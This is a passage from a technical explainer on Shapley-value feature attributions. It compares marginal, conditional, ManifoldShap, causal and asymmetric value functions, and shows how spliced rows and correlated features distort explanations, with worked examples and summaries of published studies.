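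A decision tree can split on either feature and fit equally well, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether feature 1 or feature 2 receives the entire attribution. A regression tree predicts averages of training outcomes. If those outcomes are all 0 or 1, the predictions a and b for the spliced rows must lie between 0 and 1, which keeps each marginal attribution between 0 and 0.5. A random forest averages many trees, so it has the same limit. Boosted trees add their outputs, and the sum for a spliced row can fall outside the range of the training outcomes. A neural network's output can also fall outside that range, and far from the data it may depend on the network's random initial weights.

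*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses simulations to study this kind of extrapolation in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error increases. Each shuffled row is a spliced row with one feature replaced, so it can contain the same unrealistic combinations as a row in a marginal Shapley calculation.

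Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, each ranging from 0 to 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features could be correlated. They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network on 2,000 rows, and repeated the simulation 50 times.

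When all the features were independent, all three models gave the correct ranking. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regression still gave the correct ranking.

More data helped only partly. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of the first two features to 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, with 10 the most important. Larger samples stopped the features' importance from being overstated when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the rank fell as the sample grew towards 5,000 rows and never went below 5.

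A simpler simulation shows where the errors come from. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The 200 training points lay close to a diagonal line, and shuffling x₂ spread them over the whole square, including two corners where there had been no training points.

The correct prediction is high in the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. No training points fall there, so the tree leaf that covers the corner bases its prediction on points from one end of the diagonal. Some trees use the end where both features are high and predict correctly, while others use the end where both are low and predict a low value. The forest's average prediction in the corner therefore depends on x₂, which makes x₂ look important.

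Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data generated in the same way, and the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. An explanation of any one network would partly reflect this chance variation.

Shuffling ranks the features correctly when applied to the true function, so the errors come from how the fitted models behave away from the data. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) is a later version of the study.

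A neural network doesn't always extrapolate badly. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). Their forest also overstated the importance of the two correlated features, but their network did not. The network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, and its error was about as small as the noise allowed. It had probably learned something very close to the true linear function, which also holds in the empty corners.

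### An outlier detector

Frye and colleagues tested both rules on a problem where they considered the correct explanation known. They generated datasets with different amounts of noise in the features, each with 10,000 rows and 20 features. In 99% of the rows, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. The remaining 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were close to one value and the last fifteen were close to the other.

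For each dataset, Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest, which flags rows that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Each forest detected outliers with perfect accuracy. Since an outlier's first five features broke the usual pattern, they counted an explanation as wrong unless these five had the largest attributions.

The marginal explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. But Frye and colleagues computed the conditional values from known distributions, so the test leaves out the difficulty of estimating those distributions. With real data, an analyst might have very few outliers from which to estimate how their features are related.

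The marginal rule has trouble here because combining values from different rows can create outliers. Suppose the outlier being explained has its first five features near 1 and the rest near 0, and a coalition keeps only some of the features near 0. About half of the background rows have every feature near 1. Combining one of them with the kept values produces a row with some features near 0 and others near 1, which the detector may flag even though the coalition contains none of the first five features.

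The effect is easy to calculate for an idealized detector that returns 1 for any mixed row and 0 otherwise. If outliers are rare enough to ignore in the background data, the values are:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(S), no features kept | 0 | 0 |
| v(S), features kept from only one group | 0.5 | 0 |
| v(S), features kept from both groups | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of each of the first five | 0.100 | 0.150 |
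| Attribution of each of the other fifteen | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Under the marginal rule, whichever feature joins first gets half of the total, and that is usually one of the fifteen. Each of the first five features therefore gets only three times as much credit as each of the others, compared with nine times under the conditional rule. The five still rank highest, so the idealized detector would pass the test. The wrong rankings probably arise because a real isolation forest scores mixed rows unevenly, which can reverse a smaller gap.

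Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour away from the data. That may be part of the cause, but an outlier detector that flags a mixed row is working correctly. The marginal rule would cause trouble even with a perfect detector, because replacing features creates outliers, which the detector is meant to find.

### Negative credit for accuracy

As in their drug-use test, Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over rows to measure how much each feature contributes to a classifier's accuracy. For each row, they divide the probability that the model gives to the correct class among the features. The averages add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline that depends on how common the classes are. Accuracy here means the chance that a class drawn from the model's predicted probabilities is correct. A negative average seems to mean that a feature makes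 the model less accurate.

In one experiment, a neural network was trained to classify abalone as younger or older than the median age from eight features, including four weights and three lengths. The weights and lengths are closely related because larger abalone are both longer and heavier. One feature had a large negative average Shapley value under the marginal rule, while the averages under the conditional rule were positive.

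A negative average can occur even if a model behaves perfectly. Frye and colleagues give a case that one could read as disease severity, treatment and death, in which sicker patients tend to get more treatment. To see how it works, suppose a model correctly predicts these risks of death:

| | Untreated | Treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild illness | 20% (45% of patients) | 10% (5% of patients) |
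| Severe illness | 80% (5% of patients) | 70% (45% of patients) |

Treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points at either severity, so the marginal rule gives it an attribution of −5 points for treated patients and +5 for untreated ones. But 64% of treated patients die, compared with 26% of untreated patients, because most treated patients are severely ill. The attribution therefore usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome, and treatment's average contribution to accuracy is −0.019. Under the conditional rule, the contribution is 0.037, because that rule takes into account that treated patients are more likely to be severely ill.

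All four combinations occur in this example and the model is right about each of them, so extrapolation is not the cause. The marginal rule correctly describes how the model uses treatment, but the average is a misleading measure of predictive value. Removing treatment from the model because of the negative number would make the model slightly less accurate. With the abalone data, this effect and poor extrapolation could both contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

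### When off-distribution behaviour matters

A defender of the marginal rule can reply that a model's off-distribution behaviour can still matter. The third model in the opening example returns 10 for (1, 0), which is important if the two features might stop being equal. A sensor could break, as in the earlier example, or a clerk could mistype one of two fields. A lender could start using its model in a country where income and debt are less closely related. An applicant might also change only one feature. The conditional attributions of 0.25 each do not show what the model would do in such cases.

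This is a good reason to examine a model's off-distribution behaviour, but marginal attributions are a poor way to do it. Large errors can cancel, as they do when a model returns 1,000 for both impossible inputs. The marginal rule also weights each spliced row as if the kept features were independent of the absent ones, and this weighting may be nothing like the change someone expects. Some spliced rows, such as those describing a retired child, would not occur after any realistic change. An engineer worried about a broken sensor can learn more by changing that sensor's readings and running the model.

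Researchers who recognize the instability draw different conclusions from it. Miroshnikov and colleagues still recommend marginal values when the task is to explain the model itself. Taufiq and colleagues agree that keeping a feature should mean setting its value, but argue that a model is characterized mainly by its behaviour on real data. They propose a value function that restricts the spliced rows. The next section covers this function and detectors for unrealistic inputs.

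Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the conditional rule is also sensitive to a model's behaviour where data are sparse. With exact conditional distributions, the model's outputs for inputs that never occur don't affect the explanation. But if the input being explained is itself unusual, the values that fit it may lie in a region where the model had few training rows.

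### How large the distortion is in practice

The most extreme result on real data comes from Borgonovo and colleagues, who used 506 records of Boston house prices. Their most accurate model, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variance in the test prices. For one record with a price of 8.8 thousand dollars, the model predicted 6.0. SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448, although the average price in the data is only 22.5. Some attributions for highway access were as low as −400.

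One of the spliced rows used to compute the attribution of 448 had a predicted price of −1,000, or minus one million dollars. The regression probably contains large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel for real records but not for spliced ones, as in 10(x₁ − x₂). This problem was not apparent from the regression's accuracy on test data, which was high.

Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect on a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. But when they restricted shuffling to plausible values, the importance of highway access in the network fell to about a quarter of its previous level, which they describe as inflated.

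A fall of that size can occur without bad extrapolation, because plausible replacements for a correlated feature are closer to its original value and so change the prediction less, even if the model is exactly right. In the ten-feature simulation, where the true function is known, restricting the replacements at a correlation of 0.9 reduces the importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033, a factor of five. The Boston regression gives stronger evidence of bad extrapolation. Shuffling a single zoning feature increased its error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84, and restricting the shuffling reduced the increase to 0.72.

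More recent work has tested whether similarly accurate models get the same explanations. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with a mean squared error within 15% of the best. This left 16 boosted-tree models for California house prices and 27 models for wine quality, a mix of boosted trees and averaged trees such as random forests. SHAP ranked different features first for the same input in about 10% of model pairs for house prices and 12% for wine quality.

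When two models had different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The check failed for 76% of these pairs for house prices and 66% for wine. The researchers suggest that many of the differences in top features came from the explanation method rather than the models.

Spliced rows could produce this pattern, but the test doesn't rule out other causes. Models whose errors differ by up to 15% can make different predictions for real inputs too. The sensitivity check changes one feature at a time, so it may also run the models on unrealistic inputs.

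*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports larger disagreements in some cases. It compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets, ranking features by their average absolute SHAP values. In one case, a feature ranked first in some models and eleventh out of 20 in others, though the models had nearly identical accuracy. This comparison has the same limitation, because equally accurate models can err on different rows.

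These results show that explanations can vary between good models, but not how much of the variation comes from spliced rows. Borgonovo and colleagues examine the spliced rows directly but report no results for boosted trees, which are among the most common models for tabular data. Neither they nor Spieker and colleagues test the newer tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many datasets.

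Sarpong and Commey nevertheless recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular models. They suggest also discussing conditional attributions when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. That exception makes sense, because mixing values from different rows will often produce impossible combinations when the columns have a fixed relationship. The default also seems safer for random forests than for boosted trees, because a random forest's predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes, while those of boosted trees can fall outside it.

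## Checking the substituted rows and restricting them

An analyst can check whether unrealistic spliced rows have affected a set of marginal attributions. The checks that need the least computation use only the spliced rows and the model's outputs for them, which the marginal calculation already produces. If these checks suggest a problem, or if a lot depends on the explanation, the analyst can also retrain the model and estimate conditional attributions.

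### Telling spliced rows from real ones

A classifier can measure how much the spliced rows differ from real ones:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Within each half, create spliced rows by pairing rows at random. For each pair, draw a random coalition, take its features from one row and take the rest from the other.
3. Train a classifier on equal numbers of real and spliced rows from one half.
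4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

The spliced rows should come from many different pairs of rows. If they all contained values from the same applicant, the classifier could learn to recognize that applicant's exact income instead of unrealistic combinations.

An accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't tell the substituted rows from real ones. But even a moderate accuracy can mean that many of the substituted rows are impossible. In the earlier example with two features that are always equal, half of the rows that keep exactly one feature are impossible. The best classifier would identify these and mistake the other half for real rows, so its accuracy would be only 75%.

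A developer can use the same kind of classifier to deceive an auditor. Slack and colleagues published such an attack in 2020, and Taufiq and colleagues later adapted it. The developer's model predicts from race alone when the classifier labels a row as real, and from harmless columns otherwise. The marginal attributions then largely reflect the harmless columns.

High accuracy shows that the spliced rows are unusual, but not that the model predicts poorly on them. Low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak or has too little data. Accuracy can also be low even when a few rows are very damaging. In the Boston house-price regression, the model predicted a price of minus one million dollars for one spliced row, and a few rows like that would barely change a classifier's accuracy.

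### Comparing the model's outputs

The next check is to plot the model's outputs for spliced rows beside its outputs for real rows, again using many explained inputs. Outputs far outside the range for real rows are a clear warning, as is a cluster of outputs that the model never gives for real rows.

Frye and colleagues made this comparison for their outlier detector. They first looked at coalitions that contained none of the five features that make a row an outlier. When they filled in the absent features with conditional values, the detector's scores matched those of ordinary rows. With marginal replacement, the detector labelled many of the rows outliers. In a separate plot of coalitions that included the five features, the scores for spliced rows again differed greatly from those for real data.

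An unusual output can be correct, since a good outlier detector should flag a strange row. The analyst has to look at the rows with the most extreme outputs and judge whether those rows could occur and whether the model's outputs for them are reasonable.

Normal outputs don't show that the attributions are reliable either. In the example with two equal features, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ each return 0 and 1 equally often on both real and spliced rows, so the output histograms match. Yet the marginal rule gives all the credit to feature 1 for the first model and to feature 2 for the second.

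### Refitting the model

An analyst who can retrain the model should do so several times with different random seeds and explain the same inputs each time. Large changes in the marginal attributions are a warning sign if the predictions for real rows barely change. If the conditional attributions also stay about the same, the spliced rows are the likely cause of the changes.

The two census networks of Frye and colleagues, described earlier, fit this pattern and had the same test accuracy. The second was the first trained further, with a penalty whenever switching a person's sex changed the output. Yeh and colleagues started with a network they had deliberately biased by sex, then reversed the effect of sex on unrealistic rows. The predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test rows, but sex's average marginal attribution became negative. Since both groups altered their networks on purpose,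 these results don't show how often changing the seed would have such an effect.

Attributions that are stable across random seeds can still be arbitrary. If decision-tree software always breaks ties between equal features in favour of the first column, that column will get all the credit. Reordering the columns would reveal this, and fitting a different type of model with similar accuracy might too.

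Attributions that vary across refits can still be correct for the one deployed model an auditor is examining, but they are a problem for someone who wants to learn about the applicants.

### Comparing marginal and conditional attributions

The last check is to compute marginal and conditional attributions for many inputs and plot one against the other for each feature, as Aas and colleagues did for their mortgage model. Points far from the diagonal are worth investigating.

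The error score from the section on conditional estimators is a quicker overall check. It measures how well v(S) predicts the model's output for real rows. On the abalone data, Frye and colleagues report an error of 0.0647 for marginal replacement and 0.0200 for a surrogate model. The errors on the census data were much closer, at 0.0344 and 0.0250, so the choice of rule probably matters less there.

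A large gap can occur even if the model behaves well everywhere, because correlation alone moves credit between features under the conditional rule.

The conditional estimate may also be inaccurate. Yeh and colleagues explain the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ at the input (3, −3, 10). The three features are independent, so both rules should give 30 to each of x₁ and x₂ and 0 to x₃. But 10 is an extreme value for x₃, so few rows are near it. With about 1,000 rows, two conditional estimators gave x₃ more credit than x₁ and x₂ received on average. One of them, a regression that predicts v(S) directly, still did so with 100,000 rows.

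To find the cause of a gap, the analyst can inspect the spliced rows behind the coalitions where the two versions of v(S) differ most. A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because large errors can cancel, as in the equal-features example.

### Discarding unrealistic rows

If the checks reveal a problem, one response is to keep the marginal rule but discard the spliced rows that look unrealistic. Taufiq and colleagues call this ManifoldShap and define it as

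v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Z is the region where real data lie, and do() means that the analyst sets the kept features, as in the causal argument for the marginal rule. If the intervention applies only to the numbers that enter the program, the absent features keep their ordinary distribution, except that each completed row must fall inside Z.

In practice, the analyst trains a classifier g that returns 1 for rows in Z and 0 for others, and then computes

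v(S) ≈ Σ f(x_S, r_absent) g(x_S, r_absent) / Σ g(x_S, r_absent), with both sums over the background rows r.

ManifoldShap checks whether each spliced row, which combines the kept features of the explained row with the remaining features of a background row, is plausible as a whole. It then averages the model's output over the spliced rows that pass. The method that weights similar rows also averages over background rows, but it weights each one by how closely its values for the kept features match those of the explained row.

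The earlier example of the retired child shows how this can help. ManifoldShap discards the rows describing retired children, so v(S) is 0 for every coalition and both features get 0, instead of the 10 and −10 they get under the marginal rule.

With the same background rows, the calculation needs no more model runs than the marginal rule. But if only one spliced row in 100 falls inside Z, a background of 100 rows leaves about one to average over. When there are many features, Taufiq and colleagues sample random feature orders and redraw the absent values until the row falls inside Z, which would take about 100 draws per row in this case. The explained input must also lie inside Z, so the method can't explain an outlier if Z excludes outliers.

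### Choosing the region

A classifier like the one in the first check can define the region directly. Taufiq and colleagues also define it as the set of points where the data density, p(x), exceeds a threshold ε. Densities depend on the units and the number of features, so no single threshold suits every dataset. Taufiq and colleagues choose what share of the data to exclude, such as the 1% with the lowest density, and set ε at that percentile of the estimated densities for held-out rows.

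Estimating the density is difficult with many features. Kernel density estimation, which adds up small bumps centered on the data points, has a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)) for n rows and d features. With 20 features, reducing the error tenfold would take a million times as many rows. Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder for such data. The autoencoder provides a lower bound on the density, so if the network models the data well, the estimated region will be too small rather than too large.

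A region that is too large includes unrealistic rows, and one that is too small can give credit to features the model does not use. In one simulation, the model used only x₁, and x₂ followed a sine wave in x₁ with a little noise. When the region covered all the data, ManifoldShap matched the marginal rule and gave x₂ no credit. As the region shrank, the attributions of x₂ spread out, and when it included only 80% of the data, they were no longer centred on zero.

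### What the restriction guarantees

Suppose two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z. Every row in the ManifoldShap average lies in Z, so v(S) also differs by at most δ for every coalition S. An attribution is an average of differences between two values of v, so the models' attributions differ by at most 2δ. If the models agree everywhere in Z, their attributions are identical, even if the models differ outside Z.

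The marginal and conditional rules lack this guarantee, because both start from the average prediction over all the data. If Z contains 99.9% of the data and a model's output changes by 10,000 on the remaining 0.1%, the average prediction changes by 10. This is consistent with Miroshnikov and colleagues' result for the conditional rule, because their measure of the difference between two models includes rare real rows.

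Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among all methods of drawing replacement rows that provide this guarantee, ManifoldShap stays as close as possible to the unrestricted intervention. But the guarantee doesn't cover changes inside Z, so a badly estimated region can include rows the method should exclude. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction inside Z, which may differ from the overall average.

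### How well it worked in experiments

In the main simulation, the true function was x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. Taufiq and colleagues explained this function for 500 inputs. They then added 5x₂ to its output outside a region containing 99.9% of the data and explained the modified function.

For the original function, the unrestricted interventional rule always ranked x₁ first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused x₂ first for 4% of inputs, and the conditional rule did so for more than 30%. After the change, the unrestricted rule ranked x₂ first for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. If ManifoldShap had used exactly the region where the function was unchanged, its attributions for inputs inside that region should not have changed. The rise therefore probably comes from errors in estimating the region or from sampling.

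The advantage persisted with 100 to 500 features, all with pairwise correlations of 0.9. After a similar change to the model, the marginal rule ranked x₂ first for more than 90% of inputs, while ManifoldShap ranked x₁ first for more than 80%. But in a separate test with two features and a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional rule because the region was very narrow.

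Taufiq and colleagues then tried their version of the Slack attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The model used only race inside Z, and it used two artificial columns outside Z. The marginal rule ranked an artificial column first more often than it ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and gave the artificial columns no credit.

This test was easier than a real audit because the same region defined both the attack and the defence, whereas an auditor would have to guess which region the developer had used. The zero credit is surprising, since the artificial columns contained a 1 only for African American defendants. If Z had excluded every row that broke this pattern, a 1 in either column would have revealed the defendant's race, and that column would have received credit. The estimated region probably included some impossible rows.

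All these comparisons are circular, like the accuracy tests described earlier, because they use the interventional attributions of the unaltered function as the ground truth.

### Multiplying by the density

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that doesn't need a cut-off. Joint Baseline Shapley takes a single reference row r and multiplies the model's output by the density of the spliced row:

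v(S) = f(x_S, r_absent) × p(x_S, r_absent)

A spliced row that never occurs has zero density, so the model's output for it has no effect. A second version averages over many reference rows.

They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies seven axioms:

- Linearity: v for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their separate values, and the same holds for mixtures of densities.
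- Symmetry: two features have the same effect on v if swapping them changes nothing in f, p, the explained input or the reference row.
- Dummy: a feature has no effect on v if it affects neither f nor p.
- Null: v(∅) depends only on f and p at the reference row.
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p for rows that share the explained input's values on S.
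- Robustness: if the change in a model's output times the density is never more than δ, v(S) changes by at most a fixed multiple of δ.

ManifoldShap also satisfies the robustness axiom if Z contains the points with density above ε. The multiple is then 1/ε, so a lower threshold gives a weaker guarantee.

To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier on real and spliced rows. If the classifier gives a row probability c of being real, the density is roughly proportional to c/(1 − c). In their test with the biased census network, their estimate of the importance of sex hardly changed when they altered the network on unrealistic rows. The conditional estimates fell by more than half, but for one of these, the researchers had altered the surrogate model itself. This barely changed the surrogate's validation error, so an auditor also needs to know who trained the conditional estimator.

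The trouble is that Joint Baseline Shapley explains f × p instead of f. Taufiq and colleagues show this with f(x₁, x₂) = exp(x₁²/2) and two independent standard normal features. The density is exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2)/(2π), so

f(x)p(x) = exp(−x₂²/2)/(2π)

The product doesn't depend on x₁, so feature 1 gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses. For the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), ordinary single-reference attributions are 0.65 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, while Joint Baseline Shapley gives 0 and −0.063. The features are independent, so there were no unrealistic combinations to guard against.

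If a model always returns 1, v(S) is just the density of the spliced row, so features can receive credit for making the row more or less typical even though they never change the prediction.

This also affected the results on photographs. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how quickly the model's output fell, using a score where lower is better. Ordinary single-reference attributions scored 0.504, Joint Baseline Shapley 0.549 and the conditional rule 0.556. Joint Baseline Shapley did best only when the researchers measured the output multiplied by the density.

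### Why unused features still get credit

ManifoldShap sets the kept features as the marginal rule does and avoids impossible rows, but it can still credit a feature the model never uses, as the example with two equal features shows. In that example, f = x₁, the explained input is (1, 1) and the region is Z = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. If only feature 2 is kept, the spliced rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1). ManifoldShap discards (0, 1), so v({2}) = 1. With v(∅) = 1/2 and v({1}) = 1, each feature gets 0.25, the same as under the conditional rule, so feature 2 gets half the credit.

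A better formula would not solve this problem. Suppose a method depends only on the model's outputs for rows that can occur, and its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ have the same outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method must give them the same attributions. If unused features always got zero, feature 2 would get zero for f and feature 1 would get zero for g. Both features would then get zero for both models, which is impossible because their attributions must add up to 0.5.

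An analyst who wants the attributions to add up must therefore accept either an explanation that depends on the model's outputs for impossible inputs or one that can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z restricts each feature separately, without excluding any value that the unused feature takes. But such a region can't exclude impossible combinations of ordinary values. If it contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), it also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Taufiq and colleagues defend giving an unused feature credit in other cases on the grounds that there is always a second model that matches f inside Z and uses the feature. This defence is reasonable if only behaviour on real data matters, but it won't satisfy an auditor who needs to know which columns the program reads.

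The choice of region can also have abrupt effects. Suppose the two features are nearly always equal: (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of rows, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. For f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the attributions are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, all four combinations allowed | 0.50 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, rare combinations excluded | 0.25 | 0.25 |
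| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Raising the threshold from just below 5% to just above it halves feature 1's credit and leaves the unused feature with more credit than it gets under the conditional rule. Analysts who use ManifoldShap should therefore try several thresholds and report how much the attributions change.

### Grouping correlated features

Another option is to report only the sum of the attributions for features that the data can't separate. In the equal-features example, the two attributions add up to 0.5 under either rule, whatever the model returns for the impossible inputs, so the two rules give the same explanation.

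Aas and colleagues group features by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Across all pairs of rows, τ is the share that two features put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The distance between two features is 1 − |τ|, so strongly negatively correlated features also count as close. The algorithm starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups as the distance between their least related members. This prevents a chain of moderate correlations from joining features that are barely related.

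The groups are formed once for the whole dataset, so that explanations for different people are comparable, and the individual attributions are then added up within each group. Grouping can also reveal an important factor that individual attributions hide. If ten columns measure similar things, the group may rank among the most important features even though no single column does.

Adding up the attributions afterwards doesn't remove the effect of unrealistic rows on features outside the group. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₃ is independent of them, and all three are 0 or 1. The model returns x₁, plus 6 whenever x₁ and x₂ differ and x₃ = 1. For real rows, the output is simply x₁. With the explained input (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0), the attributions are:

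| | x₁ and x₂ together | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual attributions, then added up | −1 | 2 |
| Group treated as one feature | 1 | 0 |

The calculation in the first row includes coalitions that contain x₁ but not x₂, so it runs the model on impossible inputs. The second row avoids this because x₁ and x₂ always join a coalition together. Treating groups as single features also saves computation. Aas and colleagues divided the 28 features of their mortgage model into 12 groups, which would reduce the number of coalitions from about 268 million to 4,096.

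Grouping doesn't help if the groups themselves depend on one another. Aas and colleagues report grouped attributions for two mortgage customers, and the marginal and conditional results still differed greatly for most of the 12 groups, though each group's result was a sum of individual attributions. Grouping features by Kendall's τ can also miss a relationship. In the earlier example where x₂ = x₁², τ is zero even though x₁ determines x₂.

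The main drawback is the loss of detail within each group. If two features have attributions of 2 and −3, the group gets −1, which hides two large opposing effects. If the moving company's explanation put gender and lifting ability in one group, it would no longer show which of them the hiring model uses.

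## Using causal relations among the features

Grouping correlated features avoids dividing credit between them. Another approach divides the credit according to which features cause which. It relies on interventions, but the word "interventional" has two meanings in research on Shapley values.

Suppose people borrow more when their income rises. For Janzing and colleagues, as explained earlier, setting income means changing a number in the program's input, which leaves the debt figure alone and gives the marginal rule. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead imagine changing people's actual incomes. Their debts would then rise too, and the model would receive both changes. Both groups write the value function as

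v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

For an intervention in the world, this value depends on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) note that the two kinds of intervention give the same values if no feature affects another.

Interventional TreeSHAP intervenes only on the model's inputs. If a method doesn't use a causal graph or a causal ordering, "interventional" almost certainly means the same thing there.

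### One correlation, three causal structures

Let f = x₂, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The explained input is (2, 2). At least three causal structures could produce this correlation: X₁ could cause X₂, X₂ could cause X₁, or a hidden common cause could drive both. Intervening in the world gives these values:

| | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | Hidden common cause |
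| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| v({2}) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v({1, 2}) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |

Only v({1}) changes. If X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ to 2 raises the mean of X₂ to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the other two structures, setting X₁ does not affect X₂, so the mean of X₂ stays at 0.

The attributions in the first column equal the conditional ones, and those in the other two equal the marginal ones. With a hidden common cause, the match with the marginal rule holds for any model, because setting one feature leaves the other unchanged. The matches in the first two columns depend on the model ignoring feature 1. For f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with X₁ causing X₂, the attributions are

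φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)b₂x₁

φ₂ = b₂x₂ − (ρ/2)b₂x₁

Under the causal rule, a cause gets credit for part of what its effect contributes, but not the reverse. Under the conditional rule, credit moves in both directions. For f = x₁ + x₂ and the same input, the marginal and conditional rules both give 2 to each feature, while the causal rule gives 2.9 to x₁ and 1.1 to x₂. The causal attributions can therefore differ from the other two even when those two agree.

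### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues use this value function in the ordinary Shapley formula and call the results causal Shapley values. They also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. When a feature joins a coalition, the direct effect is the change in the average output from giving the model the feature's actual value while the other absent features keep their current distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature to that value alters the distribution of those other features.

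In the first column of the table, feature 1 has no direct effect because the model ignores it. Its indirect effect is 1.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, for an average of 0.9. Feature 2 has only a direct effect, which is 2 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker receives an attribution of zero if it acts entirely through other features.

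A complete causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues ask for less. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst also says whether its features are related because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Absent features are then drawn as follows:

- If the group has a hidden common cause, draw them given the features in earlier groups.
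- If its features influence one another, draw them given the features in earlier groups and the kept features in the same group.

If all the features are in one group, the first option gives the marginal rule and the second gives the conditional rule. With several groups, the procedure assumes that any dependence between them comes from earlier groups affecting later ones.

To test the method, Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They placed the long-term trend first in the causal order, followed by the season and then the weather. They compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13°C, which is low for October but high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December.

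The marginal attributions were nearly the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal attributions gave credit to both season and temperature, and differed between the days. The assumed causal order is hard to dispute here, since the weather doesn't change the season. But neither day has a known correct attribution, and Heskes and colleagues say that user studies should check whether such explanations meet people's needs.

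### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change how the Shapley formula averages over orders. They keep the conditional value function but let some orders count more than others:

φ_i = Σ w(π) × [v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i)], with the sum over all orders π.

The weights w(π) add up to 1. The resulting values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry unless all orders have equal weight. Frye and colleagues object that symmetry forces two features with identical information to share the credit equally. If one of them fully determines the other, an analyst may prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

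To favour root causes, the analyst uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the example with X₁ causing X₂, feature 1 always joins first. It gets v({1}) − v(∅) = 1.8, and feature 2 gets the remaining 0.2. Here are the attributions of features 1 and 2 under each method:

| | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | Hidden common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
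| Conditional | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Causal | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 |

In the last column, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric method weights both orders equally and gives the conditional attributions. Heskes and colleagues object that feature 1 then gets credit even though changing it would affect neither feature 2 nor the prediction.

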